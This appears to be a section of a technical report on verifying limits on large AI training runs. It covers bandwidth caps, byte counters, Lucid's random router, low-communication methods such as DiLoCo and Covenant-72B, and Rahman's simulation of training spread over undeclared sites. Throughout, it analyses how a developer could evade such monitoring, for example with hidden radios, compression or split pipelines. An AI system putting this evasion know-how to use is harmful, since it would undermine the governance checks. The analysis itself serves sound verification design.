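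*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that chips encrypt everything they send to other chips, so that a regulator could limit the size of a group of chips by controlling how many receive the keys. The system would need a secure way to replace broken chips, which are common in large clusters. A prover who tampered with a few chips could use them to carry averaged gradients from one group to another, or could send data through the CPU instead of over NVLink.

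Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing chips by restricting the network equipment between pods. Their example uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s. The gradients occupy about 810 GB and a step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod has to send 131 GB per second. For inference, they scaled up Meta's published figures to 40,000 tokens per second per pod. At 17 bits per token, enough to number a vocabulary of 128,000, this comes to 85 KB per second, so training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

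Scher and Thiergart then allowed for better training methods by assuming that a prover could synchronize 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, which would reduce the requirement to 13.1 MB per second. They suggested a limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB per second) in each direction to make even this training about 100 times slower.

That limit is probably too low for current inference. At Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, a pod of 128 GPUs would need about 2.7 MB per second, or 22 times the limit. A limit high enough for this traffic would slow the improved training method only about fivefold, although faster chips would finish each training step sooner and so need more bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each, which would restore much of the margin.

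A limit of 1 Mb/s also makes loading a model impractical, since Llama's weights would take about 75 days to transfer. Scher and Thiergart would therefore install a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A prover could use a full-speed period to exchange gradients, but only about once every 28,000 training steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model moves data in only one direction, so a verifier could keep the outgoing link slow during these periods. They suggest that a server trusted by the verifier check the weights first.

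Such a low cap makes hidden connections more valuable. Scher and Thiergart compare 500 Mb/s to the speed of a 5G phone, and one hidden radio at that speed would give a pod 500 times its permitted bandwidth. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals.

### Splitting one model across pods

A prover could avoid exchanging whole gradients by using pipeline parallelism, which places consecutive layers of one model in different pods. The pods would then exchange each token's activations (intermediate results), which consist of 16,384 numbers in Llama 3.1 405B. Including the gradients sent back along the same path, the pods would exchange about 31,000 times as much data per token as the token's 17-bit label contains. This ratio is still large, but much smaller than for data parallelism.

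Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods that train a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with only 5,000 activations per token. Under their cap, the pipeline could process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama trained at 2.6 million tokens per second, so they conclude that the cap, with compression, slows training by a factor of about 2,000.

This comparison exaggerates the effect, because a much deeper model needs more computation for each token. If each pod held a section as large as Llama, the same GPUs could process only about 20,000 tokens per second even without a cap. With compression, the cap would then slow them about 16-fold, or about 32-fold if the returning gradients also counted toward it.

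### Lucid's random router

Lucid Computing's design is meant to make it much harder to run a pipeline across pods. It limits each pod's memory and bandwidth, and a router sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods cannot contact each other directly, so a prover cannot choose which pod receives the next set of activations.

Lucid claims that its design would make training a forbidden model at least 350 times slower. The figure comes from an appendix that the company generated with an AI research tool, and nobody has tested it. Lucid has not yet built the system and describes the figures as engineering estimates.

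The appendix assumes that each pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, which is large enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. The prover secretly wants to train one with 60 trillion. Training requires extra memory for gradients and other records, which the appendix puts at 8 bytes per parameter, or 480 TB in total. A rack has 30.5 TB of fast memory, so the model has to be spread over at least 16 racks. The appendix calculates the slowdown as

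slowdown = *v* × 2(*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*)

with these values:

- *v* = 12,000 tokens per second, the training speed per rack without restrictions
- *S* = 16, the number of sections in the pipeline
- *b* = 32,768 bytes, the size of one token's activations
- *f* = 1/16, the share of racks that hold the section a message needs
- *β* = 125 million bytes per second, the cap

Each token crosses the 15 boundaries between sections once forward and once backward, which gives the factor 2(*S* − 1). Because only one rack in 16 holds the right section, the prover has to send each message 16 times on average. The resulting slowdown is about 1,500 times. Compressing the activations to a quarter of their size reduces it to about 370 times, which is the source of Lucid's claim.

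The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on some generous assumptions. The training speed implies a peak of 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second per rack. Manufacturers often quote peaks that include operations the chip can skip when some of the numbers are zero, but ordinary training does not use this shortcut. If the usable peak is half as high, the slowdown is also half as large.

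Assigning racks to routers at random matters even more. If the operator could choose the assignment, it could put all the racks with the same section of the model behind one router, and every message would reach a suitable rack. According to the appendix, the slowdown could then fall to about 25-fold. By its estimate, 10,000 racks would need about four years for a frontier training run with a 370-fold slowdown, but about three months with a 25-fold one. Lucid therefore recommends that auditors assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After a reshuffle, moving the model's sections back into place through the cap would take 30 to 70 hours per rack.

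A prover might also get around the router by sending a short opening message and following it with the activations only if the right rack answers. To prevent this, the router would have to receive each request in full before forwarding any of it. The appendix does not discuss this method.

Random routing also creates problems for lawful users. A rack cannot keep the earlier part of a conversation ready for the next request, so the user's software has to send the whole conversation each time. Web searches and other tools have to run outside the pod. Some existing services would not fit in the pods. For example, DeepSeek's 18-server unit for generating answers has 144 GPUs, compared with 72 in Lucid's pods and 128 in Scher and Thiergart's.

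### Where a cap stops helping

None of these limits affects training that stays inside one pod. Lucid's racks have 13.5 TB of memory on the GPUs alone, enough to train a model with roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters at 8 to 16 bytes each. Time is the tighter constraint, since by the appendix's figures one rack would need about 110 years for a frontier training run. But it could train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in about seven weeks, or fourteen weeks if the rack is half as fast as the appendix assumes. Lucid excludes such models from its claim, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning inside one pod.

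Some kinds of training also send little data between pods. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so most of the work is inference. The fine-tuning method LoRA trains only a small fraction of the weights. If that fraction were one in a thousand, gradient traffic in the DeepSeek-R1 example would fall to 134 MB per second, and Lucid's cap would barely slow training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that bandwidth limits will bring modest benefits in the near term and become less effective as distributed training improves.

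Larger pods weaken a cap because more of a training run fits inside each pod and the gap between training and inference traffic narrows. A pod with more GPUs serves more users and so sends more inference traffic, but its gradient traffic stays about the same for a given model and step time because the gradients are no larger. Cankaya expects NVIDIA's copper-connected racks to grow from 72 to 576 GPUs, and Google's pods already exceed 9,000 chips. If a verifier allowed 9,000 chips the same bandwidth per chip as Lucid does, the pod could send almost 16 GB per second. Conventional training of DeepSeek-R1 across several such pods would then be only about nine times slower than with the example's 10-second steps. To restore a larger slowdown, the verifier would have to cap links inside the pod, which would probably require the manufacturer's cooperation if those links are copper.

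## Training methods that communicate less

The calculation for DeepSeek-R1 assumes that copies of a model exchange gradients at every training step. Low-communication training methods remove the need to do so. Their developers want to combine computers in different buildings or countries over slow links. They have cut the traffic between groups of accelerators several hundredfold with little loss of quality, though only for models much smaller than frontier models.

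### How DiLoCo works

Most recent work builds on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. A run consists of many rounds:

1. Every group of accelerators starts the round with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each group trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data. It uses an ordinary optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The groups do not communicate during these steps.
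3. Each group *i* subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to find the change, Δ*ᵢ* = *θ* − *θᵢ*.
4. The groups exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to *θ*. It also adds part of the changes from earlier rounds, so movement that continues in the same direction speeds up. All the groups then start the next round from the result.

The change in weights that each DiLoCo worker sends has one number for every weight, just like a gradient, so a single exchange is no smaller than in conventional training. DiLoCo saves bandwidth by making these exchanges only once every *H* training steps.

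Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained a model with 150 million parameters on eight groups of devices that synchronized every 500 steps. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from conventional training with the same amount of data and computation. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters.

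### How much traffic remains

The average rate at which each group must send data, and receive it, is

average rate = parameters × bytes per number / (*H* × step time)

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and steps of 10 seconds. If the groups exchange 16-bit gradients at every step, each needs

100 billion × 2 bytes / 10 seconds = 20 GB per second

If they exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, each needs

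100 billion × 0.5 bytes / 1,000 seconds = 50 MB per second

This is 400 times less. Synchronizing less often accounts for a factor of 100, and using fewer bits per number for a factor of four. As with conventional training, a ring all-reduce among many groups would almost double both rates.

The lower average rate would fit under Lucid's cap of 125 MB per second for a rack, but basic DiLoCo sends the data in bursts. After 1,000 seconds of computation, the groups stop training while they exchange the full 50 GB, which takes 400 seconds at 125 MB per second.

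### Sending the update in parts

Streaming DiLoCo removes most of this waiting. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of three layers each. Each fragment synchronizes once every *H* steps, but the fragments take turns. With 24 layers and *H* = 100, the groups exchange an eighth of the model every 12 or 13 steps. This cuts the peak to an eighth without changing the total number of bytes.

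The groups also continue training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, each group blends it with its own newer version of those layers. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.2 percent. The researchers also sent each number in 4 bits and found that this did not reduce quality.

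With these changes, an inspector could see a fairly steady stream of traffic instead of the rapid bursts of conventional training or the long silences of basic DiLoCo. If the 100-billion-parameter model had 108 layers, it would have 36 fragments of about 1.4 GB, and the groups would exchange one every 28 seconds. Douillard and colleagues advise letting a transfer overlap with at most five steps, or 50 seconds in this example. Successive transfers could then run together at about 50 MB per second.

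The researchers compared Streaming DiLoCo with conventional training on a model with 1 billion parameters, using two groups of accelerators. After 250 billion tokens, both methods had reached the same loss, but conventional training had exchanged 4,418 TB and Streaming DiLoCo 11 TB. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, Streaming DiLoCo needed a link of 1 to 5 Gb/s to keep the accelerators computing 95 percent of the time, while conventional training needed about 300 Gb/s.

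### Compression and pipelines

Another way to save bandwidth is to leave out most of the update. DeMo, a method from 2024, sends only the fastest-changing components. It still synchronizes at every step, so the periodic traffic pattern of conventional training remains, but each exchange is much smaller.

SparseLoCo combines this kind of compression with DiLoCo's long rounds. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe its settings for a large run. The software divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the average per parameter is

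64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits

or about 146 times less than a 32-bit number. Each group keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of it to the next update. This record seems to matter a great deal. When Douillard and colleagues dropped small values in their Streaming DiLoCo experiments, quality suffered noticeably more than when they lowered the precision of every number.

SWARM (Ryabinin et al., 2023) uses pipeline parallelism across many sites, so no site has to hold a complete copy of the model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) says SWARM can also rebalance the work when devices slow down or fail. The pipeline traffic recurs with every batch, and its volume depends on the number of tokens and the width of the layers, not the total number of parameters. As layers get wider, computation grows faster than traffic, which makes pipelines over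 slow links more practical for larger models.

### Training runs over the internet

Several teams have used these methods to train language models at separate sites. The table includes two conventionally trained models for comparison. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Lidin and colleagues tested all five models in the same way.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Synchronization | Time spent computing | MMLU (%) |
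|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | Every 100 steps (about 38 minutes) | 82% | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | Every step, with DeMo | Not given | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at a time, each with at least 8 B200s | Every 30 steps (20 minutes) | 94.5% | 67.1 |
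| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | Conventional | Not given | 65.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | Conventional | Not given | 65.6 |

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 8-bit updates, and each exchange took about 8.3 minutes. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, and its exchanges took about 70 seconds although the model was seven times larger. Anyone with suitable hardware could join its training run, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point.

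The bandwidth reported for Covenant-72B does not match the size of its updates. Lidin and colleagues assume that each participant receives at most 500 Mb/s and sends at most 110 Mb/s. Under their settings, an update is about 2 GB, which would take 145 seconds to send at 110 Mb/s. Each participant also downloads the updates of up to 19 others. Receiving that 38 GB in 70 seconds would require about 4.3 Gb/s, more than eight times the 500 Mb/s limit. The figures would roughly agree if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, or if the unit were megabytes. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the run is weak evidence that a 72-billion-parameter model can train efficiently over an ordinary household connection.

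Covenant-72B did slightly better than the two conventional models on MMLU but worse on some other tests. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense reasoning, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 for Llama 2 70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipes. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better data since then could have offset any loss from infrequent synchronization. A fair test would train the same model on the same data with frequent and with infrequent synchronization, which researchers have done only at smaller sizes.

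These runs are far smaller than frontier training runs. Rahman puts Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10²³ operations and in May 2026 considered it the largest published run based on DiLoCo. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as much computation, and GPT-5 took about 140 times as much by the research group Epoch AI's estimate. More recent models may have widened the gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Kryś and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that it is unclear how well low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. The largest run they knew of had 10 billion parameters, so the record parameter count grew about sevenfold within a year or so.

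### What limits these methods

Each group in DiLoCo must hold a complete copy of the model. Douillard and colleagues calculate that the weights and optimizer records of a 100-billion-parameter model take up about 1.1 TB in conventional training. DiLoCo adds the shared weights from the last exchange and the outer optimizer's records, increasing the total by two-thirds. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this addition in ordinary computer memory, so the accelerators need only about 2 percent more memory than in conventional training. However, a model with a trillion parameters would still need roughly ten times as much accelerator memory in every group as one with 100 billion.

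Quality also tends to fall as the number of groups grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared DiLoCo with conventional training on the same number of tokens. The groups synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo (lower is better).

| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
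|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo's penalty shrinks as models grow, but small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results, conventional training could use about 20 percent less computation and still match the 2.4-billion-parameter model that DiLoCo trained with eight groups.

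Adding groups eventually brings almost no benefit. In the original DiLoCo experiments, going from eight groups to 64 used eight times as much data and computation but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Synchronizing less often makes the model worse. Perplexity was 2.9 percent higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. Charles and colleagues also found that loss rose with longer intervals, though less for larger models.

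Bandwidth still matters for the largest models when exchanges are less frequent. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, accelerators training Llama 3.1 405B conventionally needed a 126.5 Gb/s link to spend half their time computing. With DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps, they needed 2 Gb/s. Stronger compression or Streaming DiLoCo would lower this figure.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, used the published experiments to estimate what a developer could train at many small, undeclared sites. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s, MIRI's proposed threshold for registration, and a connection of 100 Mb/s. The run can last about two years. The simulator calculates

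equivalent computation = operations performed × efficiency

where equivalent computation is what a single cluster would need for the same result. Efficiency is the product of several penalties. Infrequent synchronization costs about 2 to 10 percent and compression about 1 percent. The penalty for averaging many copies is usually the largest, and leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the computation useful. Pipelines between sites add a further penalty.

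Small sites can hold only fairly small models, so a long run trains those models on far more data than is efficient. Rahman therefore makes a second adjustment, converting the computation used into the amount that would produce an equally good model of the most efficient size.

| Equivalent computation (operations) | Sites | After adjusting for model size | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴, above MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
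| 1.0 × 10²⁵, a threshold in the EU AI Act | 34 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 1.0 × 10²⁶, a threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

Matching Llama 3.1 405B's training across 625 sites would take more than six times as many operations as doing it in one cluster.

Rahman concludes that distributed training can cross every existing or proposed computing threshold and produce models as capable as those at the frontier. The simulation supports the claim about thresholds better than the claim about capability. Adjusted for model size, even the $3.8 billion run amounts to only about a third of the compute Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. Rahman argues that this adjustment is too harsh when a developer uses modestly more than the most efficient amount of data, since developers often do so deliberately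 to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. But the largest simulated run uses 51 times the most efficient amount.

The estimates for large runs are also uncertain. Rahman derived the main penalties from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated them to up to 250 times more copies. The simulator also assumes there is enough fresh text for the largest runs, which might need tens of trillions of tokens. Rahman expects real performance to be better in most respects than the simulator predicts, and cites Covenant-72B as support.

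Rahman's bandwidth assumption uses the compression ratio from Covenant-72B, which describes the size of one participant's update. Each participant in that run also downloaded everyone else's updates, so incoming traffic grew with the number of participants. In a network of hundreds of sites that exchanged updates this way, each site would receive far more data than it sent, and 100 Mb/s might not be enough. The small runs at the top of the table depend much less on this assumption.

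### Which traffic features remain

Volume becomes a much less reliable sign of training. By the earlier estimates, 72 GPUs serving users send between 1.44 and about 27 MB per second, depending mainly on the format of the answers. Conventional training of the 100-billion-parameter model sends about 740 times the higher figure. Low-communication training, at 50 MB per second, sends about twice the higher figure and 35 times the lower one. An inspector would have to know which answer format a lawful service uses before drawing a conclusion from a twofold difference.

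Constant, simultaneous exchange also becomes less typical. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes groups that train independently and send their updates to a central synchronizer without waiting for each other, so that a run can continue when hardware fails. Its models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In such a run, bursts of traffic at different sites need not coincide, and the sites need not communicate directly. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, so a map of addresses would have connected each participant to the service but not to the others.

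Repeated exchange persists in all the DiLoCo variants, because copies that never synchronized would become separate models. The number of bytes each group sends also remains tied to the size of the model:

total bytes sent = parameters × bytes per number × number of exchanges

Each group in the 50 MB per second example would send about 390 TB over 90 days. Spreading an exchange over a longer period does not reduce this total, so byte counts over weeks are more informative than the shape of individual bursts. But an inspector can no longer calculate a fixed minimum for the total from the model's size alone. The inspector has to assume a compression method and an interval between exchanges, and new research may make both outdated. In Covenant-72B, each participant sent only about 1.6 MB per second on average.

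Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic very unlikely to expose hidden training sites, because the simulated runs can use less bandwidth than an average American household's connection. He also rejects general bandwidth caps, because they would burden the public and a state could evade them. These conclusions apply to undeclared sites. At a declared data center, the verifier can cap the links directly, and Rahman's results suggest that a strict cap would matter, since reducing each site's connection from 100 to 10 Mb/s raises the hardware cost of a run equivalent to 10²⁵ operations from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Sarbakysh and Moskvin could still use a byte counter to distinguish a basic DiLoCo run from inference.

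For undeclared sites, Rahman recommends chip registries that verify location, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and a registration threshold based on memory as well as computing power. The proposed memory threshold of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, would cut the largest model that an unregistered site could hold from about 240 billion to 91 billion parameters. Rahman estimates that a developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run equivalent to 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50 percent more.

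## Tests of byte counters and bandwidth caps

Byte counters and bandwidth caps would be among the cheapest ways to check for large training runs, if training still sends far more data than inference. The most complete public test so far seems to be Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, published in July 2026 and supervised by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Their alarms detected both kinds of training they tried, conventional and DiLoCo, but on a cluster of only four GPUs.

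### A test on four GPUs

The researchers used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, and connected the servers by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Inside each server, the GPUs exchanged data over PCIe at about 32 GB per second, roughly a twentieth of the speed of NVLink in a typical A100 training server.

For conventional training, the researchers continued training two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Mixtral mixture-of-experts model. Both runs used all four GPUs and synchronized at every step. For inference, Llama 2 70B answered questions on one server, Stable Diffusion XL generated images from captions, and Wan2.2 generated five-second videos. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with DiLoCo, as a prover might do to avoid detection.

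| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Conventional training, either model | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo training | None most of the time; peaks of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Answering questions | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB per second |
| Generating videos | Below 1 MB per second, with long gaps |
| Loading a model | Above 1 MB per second, once at the start |

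One chart caption gives the training average as about 1 GB per second, but even that is 100,000 times the traffic for answering questions. Images come much closer to the limit than text does. Videos are larger files, but they take so long to generate that the server sends less data per second.

### What the alarms caught

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set one alarm for traffic above 1 MB per second and another for more than 2 GB in an hour. The hourly alarm is stricter for steady traffic, because 2 GB an hour averages 0.56 MB per second. An image service that sent 700 kB per second all hour would set it off. The researchers consider the hourly total more reliable, because readings taken every 15 seconds can miss short bursts that a running total includes.

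In the DiLoCo run, the servers synchronized only every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the run still easily triggered the alarm. At two bytes per parameter, one update of an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB, or eight times the hourly allowance. To avoid the hourly alarm, a prover would have to spread each exchange over at least eight hours or compress it heavily.

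Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet training runs described earlier, did compress its updates heavily, but each participant still sent about 2 GB every 20 minutes, or nearly 6 GB an hour, and received much more. That run would also have triggered the hourly alarm, although its outgoing traffic was only three times the threshold.

Under a hard cap of 1 MB per second, the conventional Llama run would have needed 116 days to send its 10 TB, which took about 83 minutes at 2 GB per second. The DiLoCo run would have needed about 28 hours to send its 100 GB, which is inconvenient but hardly prohibitive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that a reasonable limit would slow training about 100-fold, but by this estimate, sending the DiLoCo run's data under the cap would have taken only about 20 times as long as sending the conventional run's data without it.

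Loading a model causes a different problem, because an inspector who looked only at total bytes could not tell it from the DiLoCo run. At two bytes per parameter, the Llama 2 model occupies 140 GB, more than that run sent in total. The researchers suggest, among other remedies, exempting infrequent bursts, but basic DiLoCo also produces them. Comparing the two directions, as the prototype's counters allow, would be safer because loading sends data one way and DiLoCo sends it both ways.

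### Would 1 MB per second be enough for a production pod?

The test servers were very lightly loaded. In the text and image tests, they received one request every two seconds, and a typical answer was about 500 words long, so they produced about 330 tokens per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a production unit of 72 GPUs could produce 720,000 tokens per second.

The estimate of 1.44 MB per second for such a unit already exceeds the limit, and it leaves out formatting. If the measured 10 kB per second came from answers at the rate just described, each token used about 30 bytes, and the production unit would need about 22 MB per second. Images would reach the limit sooner. At 700 kB per second and one request every two seconds, each image takes about 1.4 MB, so a cap of 1 MB per second would allow only about 43 images a minute.

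The researchers say their thresholds are specific to their models and cluster, but they propose a general default of 1 to 10 Mb/s (0.125 to 1.25 MB/s) between servers. A busy pod would probably exceed this. Other proposals range from much lower to much higher, partly because they apply to units of different sizes.

| Proposal | Unit | Cap per unit | Cap per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* | Rack equivalent to about 100 H100s | 100 kB per second | 1 kB per second |
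| Scher and Thiergart | Pod of 128 H100s | 125 kB per second | 1 kB per second |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Server with 2 A100s | 1 MB per second | 500 kB per second |
| Lucid Computing | Rack of 72 GB200 GPUs | 125 MB per second | 1,700 kB per second |

Lucid's cap is 125 times as high as the cap in the A100 test, but only about 3.5 times as high per GPU. At Lucid's per-GPU cap, each test server could have sent 3.5 MB per second, and the DiLoCo data would have taken about eight hours to send.

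The remaining difference comes mainly from assumptions about how busy the chips are. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* divides the 480 trillion tokens that Google processed each month among its roughly 3 million H100 equivalents, which gives about 6,200 tokens per second, or 20 kB per second, for a rack. But this average includes chips that were idle or doing other work. A cap has to allow for the busiest racks at the busiest times, so Lucid Computing starts from the most text and images a rack could process. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) similarly estimates that a pod serving customers needs a connection of several Gb/s, apart from occasional file transfers.

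Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let a prover negotiate a higher limit by demonstrating that its inference needs more bandwidth. This would give the prover a reason to exaggerate its needs, perhaps by choosing a wasteful format for its answers. A verifier could avoid much of this negotiation by calculating the limit from the pod's hardware, as Lucid does, and requiring a compact format.

It is less clear how the test applies to models that span many servers, because each inference model in the test fitted on one server, so the link carried almost nothing except requests and results. A cap between individual servers would stop a model spread over 18 of them from working, and nobody seems to have published a test of a cap around a whole 18-server pod.

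### Who enforces the limit

The A100 prototype ran as software on the prover's own servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because the prover controls both the measurements and the reports. They estimate that a similar monitor would take a few weeks of engineering and require no new hardware, which makes it attractive for voluntary reporting within one country. A treaty between rivals would need equipment that the prover cannot alter without being detected.

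The engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that enforces the limit in separate hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 it limited the bandwidth of individual server trays, the units that slide into a rack. It did this with data processing units (DPUs), which are programmable network processors with their own memory and software. They describe the work as a success but give no speeds, workloads or results of attempts to defeat the limit. There seems to be no public report of a later test on a production cluster.

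In principle, a DPU is a good place for a limiter because it can count and delay packets without reading them, and it can run outside the control of the server's software. Many AI servers already have DPUs. However, the verifier would have to control the DPU's software and confirm that no other connection leaves the tray. In a rack with NVLink between trays, a limit on network traffic would not affect NVLink traffic, so the rack could still train or run one large model.

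Lucid Computing suggests connecting two limiters in series, one made by each side. Data would have to pass through both, so neither side could raise the limit by tampering with its own device.

### Byte totals, flow records and packet traces

A bandwidth cap requires only byte totals. The table compares what a verifier could learn from totals at a pod's boundary with what flow records and packet traces would add.

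| Question | Byte totals | Flow records | Packet traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it training or inference? | Usually clear for conventional training across pods; less certain for low-communication training | Stronger evidence, from the direction and regularity of exchanges between machines | Finer timing, but probably little more certainty |
| Which model is it? | Not identifiable; for conventional training, a rough idea of its size | A better estimate of its size and how the operator divided it among GPUs | Sometimes identifiable from a short list of known models |
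| How much computation did it use? | A rough estimate that depends on assumptions about the training method | An upper limit, from the number of GPUs in the job and how long it ran | About the same as flow records |
| Where did the traffic go? | Only which link it crossed | Endpoints, unless a tunnel hides them | Endpoints, if the headers are readable |

Flow records are particularly useful for estimating computation. Suppose they show that 1,024 H100s worked on one job for 30 days. Each can perform at most about 10¹⁵ standard 16-bit operations per second, so the job used no more than

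1,024 × 2.6 million seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is above MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴, so the verifier would have reason to investigate. If the same records showed only 100 GPUs, the job could not have reached the limit in that time at this precision. The verifier could not determine from byte totals how many GPUs took part, or how efficiently they worked even from a complete packet trace.

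Byte totals reveal little more than how busy a pod is. Flow records also show which machines work together and when the operator starts large jobs, which might be useful to a competitor. Packet traces of users' connections could expose what those users discuss with a chatbot. The most intrusive methods examine content. Cankaya and colleagues propose a fingerprinting scheme in which an auditor can later demand the data itself for checking. They would keep confidential data inside the facility at all times, even when it is encrypted. The same rule would be sensible for packet traces.

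Byte counters need far less storage than packet traces. A counter that stores an 8-byte total every 15 seconds produces about 46 kB a day. A 400 Gb/s link can carry about 5.5 million full-sized packets per second, so a trace that stores 16 bytes per packet would take up about 7.6 TB a day. The same link can carry up to 595 million of the smallest packets per second, which would make the trace about 100 times larger.

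Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether a 32-core server could calculate a fingerprint, or hash, of every packet at this speed. With most of the methods tested, the server kept up with the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but it fell behind when they were 512 bytes or less. A BlueField-3 DPU reached only about 162 Gb/s, even with its built-in encryption hardware, because each packet had to pass through its memory twice. Amodo Design concludes that a site with more than 10,000 links would probably need specialized chips, since the alternative is a bulky server for every link. Recording only sizes and times would take less work than hashing, but the equipment would still have to receive every packet. Cankaya lists making enough fast taps as one of the unresolved problems.

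With byte totals alone, a backup, a busy image service or a model being loaded could cause false alarms. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test scientific simulations or the small experiments that take up much of a developer's computing time. Flow records could explain many false alarms by showing, for example, that the data came from a storage server. Packet traces could explain a few more, but a classifier that depends on packet details is more likely to fail after a software update.

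Padding and dummy flows can only increase a byte total, so byte totals are the hardest traffic measurement to falsify, as long as the verifier controls the counter and the counter covers every link.

To enforce a limit on large training runs, a verifier could collect byte totals everywhere and request flow records only from pods that set off an alarm. Packet traces would rarely add enough to justify their cost and the loss of privacy. But if the agreement restricted which models a prover may run, none of the three would be enough, and the verifier would need to examine content.

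### Training that sends little data

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that limits on communication might barely slow reinforcement learning. Since most of that work is inference, a developer could run the inference on monitored servers under the cap and calculate the weight updates at a hidden site.

The monitored servers would still need the updated weights, and a cap slows their delivery. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1's weights occupy 671 GB. They would take almost eight days to arrive at 1 MB per second, but only an hour and a half at Lucid's cap. A counter would also record repeated large incoming transfers, while an ordinary service rarely has to reload its model. The post replies that reinforcement learning can tolerate late updates and that developers could use smaller models. It therefore recommends supplementing the cap with at least one other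 check:

- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes
- confirming that the declared model accounts for almost all of their memory or computation
- recalculating a sample of their outputs very accurately

The author at first doubted that governments could introduce such checks at short notice, but later judged that they probably could.

Adapter training, such as LoRA, also sends little data. A cap of 1 MB per second would slow the exchanges in the earlier LoRA example 134-fold, but Lucid's cap would hardly affect them. A cap high enough for a busy production pod may therefore not prevent LoRA. How much this matters depends on the agreement, because a ban on training new models may still allow LoRA, which adapts an existing one.

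### Training inside the boundary

The cap doesn't limit training that stays inside one pod, so smaller pods make a violation harder. MIRI points out that smaller pods also cost more to monitor. They can interfere with inference if the operator processes prompts on one group of machines and generates answers on another. To avoid this, the verifier could treat both groups as one unit, or the operator could put machines for both steps in each pod.

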